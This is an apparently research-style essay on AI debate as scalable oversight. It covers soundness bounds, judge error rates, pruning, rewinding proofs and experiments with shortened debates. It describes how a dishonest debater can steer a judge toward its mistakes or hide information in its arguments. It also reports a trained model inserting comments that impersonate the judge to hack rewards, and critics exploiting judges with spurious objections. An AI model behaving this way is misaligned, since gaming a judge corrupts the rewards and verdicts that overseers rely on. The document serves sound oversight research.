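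Real judges make both random and systematic errors. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Roger Dearnaley lists fatigue, hurry, stress and manipulation among the causes of human mistakes. He says some causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce directed and predictable ones. Repeating questions reduces the random errors, and $\eta$ must account for the errors that remain.

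### What if Alice can steer Bob to the judge's mistakes?

The weakest part of the calculation is the phrase "whatever decomposition Alice finds". Alice determines the branches from which Bob draws at random. If she can build an argument in which the judge misjudges every final claim Bob might pick, then $\eta=1$ and the soundness guarantee fails.

She doesn't need to go that far. When she claims that 66 of 99 subclaims are true at each of two levels, Bob can reach 66 × 66 = 4,356 final claims. To defend a false conclusion, she has to lie about at least 17 subclaims at the first level and 17 under each of those, which makes 289 false final claims. If the judge accepts all 289, she wins every debate, even if the judge is right about the other 4,067. She therefore needs the judge to be wrong about only 6.6% of the final claims, or 1.7% with a third level.

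How easily Alice can find such an argument depends on how the judge's errors cluster. If the judge misjudges each final claim independently with 2% probability, a given decomposition will have about 2% of its weight on mistakes. Even the worst of a million unrelated decompositions would have only about 3%, just inside the limit. But if the judge misjudges everything in 2% of decompositions and nothing in the rest, Alice needs to try only about 50 to find one the judge gets wrong.

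Alice has a lot of freedom in choosing her arguments. Holland and colleagues study a debater who uses such freedom to pass hidden information to the judge. Many strategies win a debate, so the debater can pick one that also carries the information. A debater who wants to exploit the judge's mistakes could choose among decompositions in the same way.

Letting Bob override the judge doesn't improve the depth condition. Suppose Bob can replace the judge's answers to final claims whose total weight is at most $\eta$. When Alice lies, an honest Bob who knows the judge's mistakes can correct them all, so she loses at least $\rho^{-m}$ of debates. When she is honest, a dishonest Bob can leave the judge's mistakes in place and reverse correct answers with total weight $\eta$, so she can lose up to $2\eta$ of debates. The override raises both bounds by $\eta$, so the condition is still $\rho^{-m}>2\eta$.

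### How to measure the judge's error

To measure $\eta$, a developer has to test the judge on the claims that Bob reaches when Alice is trying to exploit the judge:

1. Choose questions whose answers the developer knows but the judge does not.
2. Train an Alice to find decompositions that put as much of Bob's sampling weight as possible on misjudged claims.
3. Let Bob sample final claims from those decompositions in the usual way.
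4. Have a larger expert team check the judge's answers to a random sample of these claims.

The team needs more checks as depth increases. With $\rho=4$, it has to show that the error rate is below 3.125% for two levels, 0.78% for three and 0.20% for four. Even if it finds no mistakes, it needs 95 checks for two levels, 382 for three and 1,533 for four to reach 95% confidence. Any mistakes it finds increase the number of checks.

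The developer can also directly measure how often Alice loses when she defends answers known to be correct and how often she loses when she defends answers known to be wrong. If she loses clearly more often with the wrong answers, a threshold between the two rates will distinguish the two cases, and nobody has to grade the final claims. This check depends on Alice lying as well as she can, because weaker lies would make the judge look more reliable than it is.

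Both measurements might not hold for harder questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors that don't resemble human mistakes and produce arguments that people can't evaluate. A judge with a 2% error rate on questions with known answers could have a much higher one on those arguments. A more capable Alice might also find decompositions that the test missed, so the measured $\eta$ is only a lower bound on what she could exploit. Developers would need to repeat the measurement as she improves, and reduce the depth or require stronger evidence if $2\eta$ came close to $\rho^{-m}$.

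## Do pruning guarantees survive when the argument is not a fixed tree?

Game-playing programs also prune, and they can do it without changing the result. The standard method is alpha-beta pruning, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed in 1975. It relies on a fixed game tree, in which the rules determine every position and its score before the search begins. In a debate, Alice and Bob build the tree themselves, each wants to win, and their words can change meaning as they argue.

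### Pruning that never changes the result

Suppose Alice has three possible arguments and Bob has three replies to each. The judge can score all nine endings, and Alice wants a high score.

| Alice's argument | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score if Bob replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Safety | 4 | unread | unread | at most 4 |
| Speed | 5 | unread | unread | at most 5 |

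The search reads the first row and finds that Alice can get 6 by arguing from cost. It then reads Bob's first reply to the safety argument, which scores 4. Since Bob can always give that reply, the safety argument is worth at most 4 to Alice, and the search skips the other two replies. It rejects the speed argument after one reply for the same reason, so it reads five scores instead of nine.

The result is 6 whatever the four unread scores are. Bob will not choose those replies if their scores are high, and low scores would only make the two arguments worse for Alice. Pruning therefore gives the same result as a full search, even if the judge's scores are wrong. If each score is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one.

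In deeper trees, the search tracks two numbers. Alpha is the highest score Alice can already secure, and beta is the lowest score Bob can already hold her to. The search leaves a position as soon as the scores found so far rule out a value between alpha and beta for that position.

The saving depends on the order of the search. If it reads the weakest arguments first and Bob's worst replies first, it may have to read all nine scores. If it always tries the best move first, a tree with $b$ moves per turn and an even number of turns $d$ takes

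$$2\,b^{d/2}-1$$

scores instead of $b^d$. The search has to establish that Alice can get at least 6 and that Bob can hold her to 6. For the first, it needs one good move at each of Alice's turns and every possible reply by Bob, which gives $b^{d/2}$ endings. The second takes the same number with the roles reversed. The two sets share one ending, which is where perfect play leads. With ten moves per turn and six turns, the search reads 1,999 scores out of a million, or about twice the square root.

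A debate prunes far more than alpha-beta does, because the judge scores only one ending. But it skips a branch because nobody chose it, whereas alpha-beta first needs a score that makes the branch irrelevant.

### When the debaters choose the branches

A bad choice of branch can give a debate the wrong result, whereas it only makes alpha-beta slower. If Alice argues from safety and Bob overlooks the reply that scores 4, she may get 8 instead of the 6 that a full search would give. The result is certain to match a full search only if both debaters play perfectly.

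Barnes and colleagues saw a related difficulty in their human debates of 2019. The dishonest debater would often divide the problem in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they could only attack this argument than when they had presented one of their own. The researchers therefore had both debaters present arguments at the same time and then object to each other's. Each debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and the debate continued with one of the challenged objections. The researchers had no rule for choosing which one, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

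These rules also prune any claim that both debaters accept. The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so it treats undisputed claims as true. If both debaters accept the same falsehood, nobody examines it. Barnes and colleagues argue that the assumption doesn't affect which strategy is best, as long as an honest debater would beat every dishonest one. They had not worked out how it would affect training, where both debaters may start out dishonest.

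### When Alice writes the tree as she goes

A chess program searches a fixed tree, but Alice can write the lower branches of her argument after seeing which branch Bob took. Li and colleagues' soundness bound still holds because she must answer every subclaim at a given level before Bob draws one of them.

In the example with 66 supporting papers, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of Alice's answers about those papers are false. If Bob named a paper before Alice answered, she could tell the truth about that paper and give the false answers on others, and he would never catch her. Because she answers first, Bob's random draw picks a paper with a false answer with probability at least 17/66, whatever she later writes below it in the tree. The tree therefore only has to be fixed one level at a time.

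The matching lower bound applies only to a given tree, and Alice may be able to support the same claim with a different, less sensitive argument.

### When the same words change meaning

One of the questions in the human debates was about a block of ice with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two ways:

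- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.
- If it means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over.

The dishonest debater could switch to the second meaning when the honest debater disputed the increase, and to the first when the honest debater disputed the spill.

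Soundness fails here because the proof assumes that a false conclusion requires at least one false subclaim. The iceberg argument has two steps that must both be true, so $\rho=2$, and under this assumption random sampling would catch the lie at least half the time. But each step becomes true when Bob challenges it, so he might never catch the lie.

Precise wording would solve the problem, but arguments in these debates were limited to 250 characters, which left too little room for it. Barnes and colleagues list several things that "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean, depending on whether it includes the air, whether it refers to volume or weight, and whether the iceberg displaces water or air. The judge can't simply rule against vague debaters, because honest ones are sometimes vague too.

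Alpha-beta also assumes that a position has the same score however the players reached it. In the human debates, the judge sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand the final claim. Removing those rounds would save reading time but could change what the judge was deciding.

### Questioning a separate copy

As in the prime-counting debate, where a copy of Alice had to explain "between", Bob can settle the meaning of "the iceberg" by questioning a copy of Alice saved immediately after she made her argument. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, Bob disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, he disputes the claim that displacement increases. If copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

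This also works for computations that nobody could write down. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the result of a computation with $2^{100}$ steps, and even one state of the computer's memory is too long for the judge to read.

1. Alice gives a short, vague description of the state halfway through.
2. Bob can ask copies of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, about individual bits of that state. If they would answer consistently, Alice is in effect committed to an exact state.
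3. At least one half of the computation must then contain an error, and Bob picks that half. He can predict the copies' answers because he is a copy of the same model.
4. They repeat this until they disagree about one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.
5. If Alice changes one of those bits to make the step look correct, Bob puts the same question to the early copies and shows the judge that their answer contradicts hers.

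This proof assumes that the debaters can find errors in exponentially large computations, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Copies can also hurt an honest debater. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest copy gives a misleading answer 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten answers will be misleading. A commenter similarly worried that someone could ask a question so obscure that two honest debaters would answer it differently. Showing the judge all ten answers would help but take more of the judge's time.

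Since people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes. In the first, when a debater gives a surprising answer, the debaters return to an earlier round and replay the debate from there, with that debater held to the answer. The second uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room at the start, and Alice's absent teammate later answers Bob's question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Bob's team wins if his teammate can tell this answer from Alice's. The researchers hadn't tested this version, and a commenter pointed out that Bob's teammate would guess correctly half the time, so a team that expected to lose should always issue a challenge.

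Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game with copies has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose if they make different moves. Teammates need to be predictable to each other, which also makes them predictable to their opponents. Without an equilibrium, training has no stable outcome to converge to, even if each lie is easy to expose.

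### When several branches rest on the same claim

Different branches of a debate often depend on the same fact. Li and colleagues' soundness bound still holds, provided each claim has the same truth value wherever it appears. The proof follows a single path down the tree and doesn't require other branches to be independent.

Overlap can even help Bob. Suppose Alice claims that 99 subclaims are all true, and each subclaim is true only if the answer to every one of the same 99 questions is "yes". The correct answer to one question is "no". With $\rho=99$ and two levels, the general bound guarantees Bob only a 1 in 9,801 chance of catching her. But the bad question makes all 99 subclaims false, so his first pick is certain to be false, and his second finds the bad question with probability 1/99.

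The lower bound of $\rho^d$ assumes that the final questions are all distinct, so it doesn't apply here, where there are only 99 distinct questions. Li and colleagues prove a more general bound, which uses the sensitivity of the whole tree to its distinct questions. That sensitivity is 99 here, so a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 90 questions.

A shared claim is dangerous if the judge is persistently wrong about it. Suppose 33 of Alice's 66 supporting papers depend entirely on whether a certain instrument was calibrated. If it wasn't calibrated but the judge believes it was, this one mistake carries half of Bob's sampling weight. But with $\rho=4$ for the choice of papers, the depth condition only allows mistakes with a total weight of less than 12.5%.

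The requirement of one truth value also means that Alice has to include enough context in each subclaim for someone to judge it alone. "The effect was large", for example, may be true of one drug and false of another.

### Checking a robust computation without an honest debater

All of these protocols except alpha-beta need an honest Bob, even if he only draws at random and checks sensitivity. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They replace Bob with a checking program that can consult the judge, and they require the computation to be $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judge's answers change.

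Suppose a review combines a million judgements, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 5% of them changed. If Alice submits a list of answers that leads to a false conclusion, more than 5% of those answers must be wrong. A program that asks the judge 59 of the questions, chosen at random, will find at least one wrong answer more than 95% of the time. In general, if the conclusion would stay the same when any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements changed, about $3/\varepsilon$ checks give the same confidence, however long the list is and without anyone knowing where the errors are.

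The program also has to check that Alice combined the answers correctly and asked the right questions. When all the questions are known in advance, existing proof systems can do this while reading only a few entries from her list. Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as in a review that first selects studies and then asks about the selected ones. Before checking an answer about a study, the program must run further checks on the first stage to confirm that it selected that study.

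At this point, Alice could choose among several slightly different lists of first-stage answers, depending on what the program had sampled. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having her send a checksum of each stage's answers at the start, a short summary that would probably change if she changed the list. One version of their protocol works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it multiplies the number of questions to the judge by the number of stages. Another version uses cryptography to bring the number of questions back to about $1/\varepsilon$, but its guarantee covers only cheaters with realistic computing power.

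Robustness also helps with persistent errors. Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of the million questions, and the conclusion would survive changes to 5% of the true answers. The judge's answers then still lead to the right conclusion. But if Alice lists the true answers, 59 checks will reveal at least one disagreement with the judge about 70% of the time. To pass reliably, she has to list the answers the judge would give, including the wrong ones.

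The program could allow for the judge's errors by counting how often the list and the judge disagree. An honest list disagrees with the judge on 2% of the questions. A list with a false conclusion differs from the truth on more than 5%, so it disagrees with the judge on more than 3%. Distinguishing 2% from 3% takes about 2,600 checks if the chance of mistaking either kind of list for the other is to be 5%. Counting works only if $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the judge's error rate, which resembles the factor of 2 in the depth condition.

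If the questions are fixed in advance, Alice can't steer the program towards the ones the judge gets wrong, which removes the main weakness of the depth condition. But someone else then has to work out how to divide the problem.

### Why the proof has to work for any judge

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE. Its proof depends on knowing how each step of the computation works, so the theorem may not remove the need for a second debater when we don't know how the steps work.

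The proof turns logical steps into polynomials. For example, "$x$ and $y$" becomes the product $xy$, which, for inputs of 0 or 1, is 1 only if both are 1. The checker can then evaluate this product at other points, such as $x=3$ and $y=5$, where a false claim is easier to expose. Human judgement has no such extension. If we replaced the letters of a contract clause with arbitrary numbers and asked a lawyer about it, the question would have no answer.

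A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. Debate does, because it narrows the dispute to an ordinary question that the judge can answer, and nobody needs to know how the judge reaches the answer. UK AISI thinks a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Human judgement is difficult to model, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that we also don't know what capabilities future AI systems will have.

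With this generality, no method can efficiently check a computation whose output depends on every answer. Robustness excludes such computations. Relativization also doesn't protect against a biased judge, because the proof assumes the judge's answers are correct.

### Rewinding a model so that its answers cannot adapt

Spot checks fail if Alice can make up each answer after hearing the earlier questions. Suppose she claims to have a rota that assigns three people to two shifts, morning and evening, with no two people sharing a shift. Any rota she writes down must put at least two people on the same shift, so checking a random pair exposes her at least a third of the time. If she only answers questions, she can say "morning" for the first person she is asked about and "evening" for the second, and she will always pass.

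If Alice is an AI model, the checker can save her state, ask about the first person, restore the saved state, and ask about the second. She then answers the second question with no memory of the first. Her possible answers from that state amount to a fixed rota, so each pair again exposes her at least a third of the time, and eight random pairs would expose her about 96% of the time.

Guan and colleagues use this idea to build what they call rewindable interactive proofs. Their protocol for robust computations works as follows:

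1. Alice carries out the whole computation and prepares a record of every question, answer and intermediate result. She encodes it so that any two different records differ in many places, but she doesn't send it.
2. The checker saves her state. It does so again after each later stage of the proof.
3. Whenever the checker needs an entry, it restores the relevant state and asks for that entry alone.
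4. The checker uses such entries to verify that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
5. It picks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ of the recorded questions at random and puts them to the judge. It rejects the claim if any of the judge's answers differs from the record.

A false claim passes at most a third of the time. Possible failures in checking and reading the record contribute two twelfths, and the chance that the sample contains no wrong answers contributes a sixth. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the judge answers 36 questions per run. Twenty-six runs reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a trillion.

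An honest Alice always passes, and her work grows linearly with the length of the computation. The checker reads the description of the computation once, and its remaining work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on $1/\varepsilon$. The number of questions to the judge no longer grows with the number of stages. The guarantee holds against a cheater with unlimited computing power and doesn't rely on cryptography.

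Rewinding a model is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues prove that any protocol with several provers who can't communicate can be run on one rewindable model with the same error. The reverse is possible but takes many more repetitions to reach a low error. If the checker reads 100 entries and accepts a false claim a third of the time, converting the protocol to two separate provers only guarantees that the checker accepts a false claim at most 99.3% of the time. Getting this below 5% would take about 450 repetitions, compared with three for the rewindable model.

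### The handwritten-digit test

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment with MNIST handwritten digits. As in that experiment, the judge was an image classifier that sees only six pixels. It was right on 59.4% of random six-pixel selections. Each computation showed the judge many such selections from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image was a particular digit.

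The researchers used 50 images and increased the number of selections from 256 to about 67 million ($2^{26}$). They set the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. The table gives median results for some of the sizes, with running times as multiples of the time needed to do the computation directly.

| Selections in the vote | Questions to the judge | Checker's time | Alice's time |
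|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The checker asked a median of about 76 questions at every size, because the number depends on $\varepsilon$ and not on the length of the computation. The median $\varepsilon$ was between 0.30 and 0.32, so about 30% of the votes would have had to change to reverse the result. For a closer vote, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the same certainty would take about 2,800 questions.

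At the largest size, the checker asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the full computation, but this does not show that the protocol was needed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling about the same number of votes directly, without Alice, would estimate a majority just as well. Their protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test involved neither. They also selected images with a clear majority and chose the pixels at random, whereas the debaters in 2018 chose pixels to influence the judge.

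The running times also need careful interpretation, because looking up the classifier's stored answers took almost no time, which made direct computation unusually fast. With a slow or expensive judge, the checker would have an advantage at much smaller sizes. But the protocol does not count the work of saving and restoring Alice's state. The checker restores that state before every question to her, and for a large model each restore means copying it.

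Rewinding must also restore everything that Alice can use as memory. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if she has external storage that the checker does not restore. A model with internet access could post the first question somewhere and read it after being rewound. Even a clock could break soundness, since in the rota example Alice could answer "morning" before a certain time and "evening" after it. The copies in a debate must likewise have no way of finding out what happened after they were saved.

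The proof treats the judge as a fixed function whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A human judge can't be reset between questions, so a person who has just rejected five papers may judge the sixth differently. Giving each sampled question to a different person would avoid this, as long as the answer didn't depend on who was asked.

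## What happened when debates with real judges were shortened?

The proofs describe a judge by an error rate. In experiments, the judge is a person or a language model, and researchers shorten the debate and count the wrong verdicts. Some have shown the judge less evidence, some have removed rounds, and some have limited how many facts the judge can check. In most of these debates, Alice doesn't divide her claim into subclaims, so removing a round removes speeches about the same answer, unlike stopping a recursive debate one level higher in the tree.

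### Showing the judge less evidence

Irving and colleagues varied the number of visible pixels in their 2018 debates about handwritten digits:

| Pixels shown | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |

Showing the judge two fewer pixels lowered its accuracy by 11.2 percentage points without a debate but only 3.7 with one, because the debaters chose which pixels to show. Even with a debate, the judge's error rate rose by a third, from 11.1% to 14.8%.

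*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates on questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could make arguments and quote from the story, and a program checked the quotations. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge, the judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Removing the arguments helped because the debater with the wrong answer used them to lie.

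In the same study, human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. Most of these mistakes came from bad pruning by the honest debater, who never opened the branch that would have won. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. The judge had been inattentive in 25% of them.

### Removing rounds

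In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. The model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The researchers think the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on, and that better quotations from the honest debater would reduce the decline.

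The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments, so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third. They also wanted to prevent human judges from ending a debate too early, which Michael and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges sometimes do. A model judge's confidence would be a poor guide to when to stop. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and they report that it stayed more than 98% confident through such a reversal in 25% of cases.

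In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of questions, with 128 from each of nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the four judges were of equal or lower ability. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. The researchers also read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often already pointed out the flaw, and another round is unlikely to help a judge who ignores a correct objection.

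A null result like this can't rule out small effects. If a judge is right on about 80% of 128 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Pooling several datasets narrows that margin, but whether the depth condition holds can depend on differences of one or two points.

Debate can also take place within a panel of judges. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tests a judge made up of several Qwen3-14B agents, and scores it with kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

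| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round provides 77% of the total gain and more than doubles the cost. The paper attributes the decline after the third round to noise and accumulated errors, but the decline is only 0.011.

More discussion can also erase useful disagreement between judges. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports on model judges who debate a verdict among themselves. With six judges and 298 cases, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 55.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy barely changed, so the judges now agreed on their wrong verdicts too. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing each other's views produced about 80% of the increase. A developer who uses disagreement to find doubtful cases should therefore collect the verdicts before the judges confer.

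### One critique without rebuttals

The most detailed test of removing rebuttals is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which uses 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposes an answer, and another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. Unlike the judge in the story debates, this judge sees the whole problem and answer.

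The baseline is a one-sided defence, in which the proposer argues for the answer without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain over one-sided defence (points) | Judge checked, full debate | Judge checked, no rebuttals |
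|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% | 25% |

In the first three pairings, removing the rebuttals made no statistically significant difference to the scores, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain from debate, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. For the first pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain to 7.3 points. In the last two pairings, the gain was not statistically significant, with or without rebuttals.

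Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example that shows why one critique can be enough. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposed program rejected a request as impossible only if $s<n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing input, the judge checked the case $n=3$, $s=3$, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program. Stopping there was safe because the dispute had already reached a claim that the judge could settle.

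In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program had a special rule for zero. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, so the judge had little to gain by listening to it.

Removing the rebuttals roughly halved how often the judges in those two pairings checked anything, although their scores barely changed. These rates are imprecise because they come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict, but they suggest that how a judge decides can change even when its score barely does.

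In the tree problem, the critic could point directly to the faulty condition in the program. The experiment doesn't test obfuscated arguments, where a first critique can't give the judge a failing case to check.

### Letting the judge check a few facts

A small experiment posted online varied the judge's power to check. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B held three-round debates about invented countries, one defending a correct answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the description of the country, but could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported particular statements. There were 106 questions with three debates each, 318 in all. The table gives the dishonest debater's win rate:

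| Checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

A single check raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from about 6 to 28. With 20 checks, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, although a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%.

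In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the model answering the judge's questions had wrongly rejected something the honest debater said. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid but didn't mention disputes, and the model answered "no" instead of "not addressed". These mistakes are partly due to a flaw in the experiment. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes happened because it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's argument.

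The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this second mistake because its rules specify what Bob checks and what follows from the result. Here, the judge had to choose a statement and decide what it implied. Checking a few statements can make a verdict worse if they are irrelevant to the conclusion.

### Accuracy and the advantage of honesty

A judge can be accurate without giving the AI a reason to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI states an answer and the judge always believes it. This is about as short as a debate can get. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of the paper's sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be right just as often, but it would have believed the model just as readily if the model had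 lied.

They propose measuring the agent score difference instead:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\top}-\log p_{\bot}.$$

Here, $p_{\top}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, honesty's advantage is about 0.29. In OpenTrust, both are 1 and the advantage is zero.

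The researchers compared debates of two and four turns on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2:

| Format | 2 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters speak one after the other | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Debaters speak simultaneously | 1.383 | 1.423 |

The judge scored 1.235 with no argument. Neither change in the number of turns had a significant effect. For simultaneous debates, the judge's average probability for the true answer rose from about 84.6% to 85.6%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that Irving and colleagues' theory predicts that additional turns help only on harder problems.

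For simultaneous debates between identical debaters, the new measure is equivalent to measuring judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is honest. So it doesn't overturn the earlier findings about rounds in such debates. It matters more for comparing debate with one-sided formats. Both measures are limited because the dishonest debaters were models told to lie, and a model trained to win might find lies that these models never tried.

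### What changes when the debaters are trained

Labelling accuracy is an average over the arguments that debaters currently make, and training changes those arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model began inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The rewards the judge gave kept rising while the model's answers got worse.

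A test before training could easily miss such a weakness. Suppose one in 1,000 solutions written before training contains a comment of this kind, and the judge always accepts those solutions. Even if all of them are wrong, they lower the judge's measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. If training raises the share of solutions with these comments to 90%, the judge will accept at least 90% of solutions, whether or not they are correct.

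Kenton and colleagues compared debates of different lengths under this pressure. In the shortest format, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The second added a critique from Bob, and the third added a rebuttal from Alice. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate, and their average was the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

With the normal judge, adding the critique raised Alice's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked. In preliminary runs, adding the rebuttal gave no further advantage.

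The rebuttal did help when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were most reliable with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a single critique. A developer who had seen only the test-time results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* might have removed a round that was useful during training. That paper explicitly limits its conclusion to labelling with untrained debaters.

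In the longer debates before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. They seem to have helped by directing the judge back to the mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate protects the judge.

The researchers also had to shorten the speeches. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Such explanations were important because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Finding a faulty step was not enough to decide this, and the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

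Other training experiments had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also improved answers to mathematics problems by training debaters, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by choosing the best of several speeches. They found that rounds of criticism improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

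### Which of the theory's conditions have these experiments measured?

The experiments have measured some conditions only indirectly, and the closest available measurements leave out something important.

| Condition | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stability, $\rho$ | Guan and Hou examined whether subclaims were coherent with the claim above them | How far wrong subclaims can change the conclusion |
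| Judge's error by depth, $\eta_m$ | Khan and colleagues measured accuracy after each number of rounds | Errors on the smaller claims that a recursive debate reaches |
| Debaters close to equilibrium | Kenton and colleagues (2026) matched debaters from nearby stages of training | Whether both debaters had missed a better strategy |

Coherence is a poor proxy for stability, because a proof with 99 necessary steps can be perfectly coherent and still have $\rho=99$. Measuring stability would require an explicit rule for combining the answers to the subclaims, which most natural-language debates don't have.

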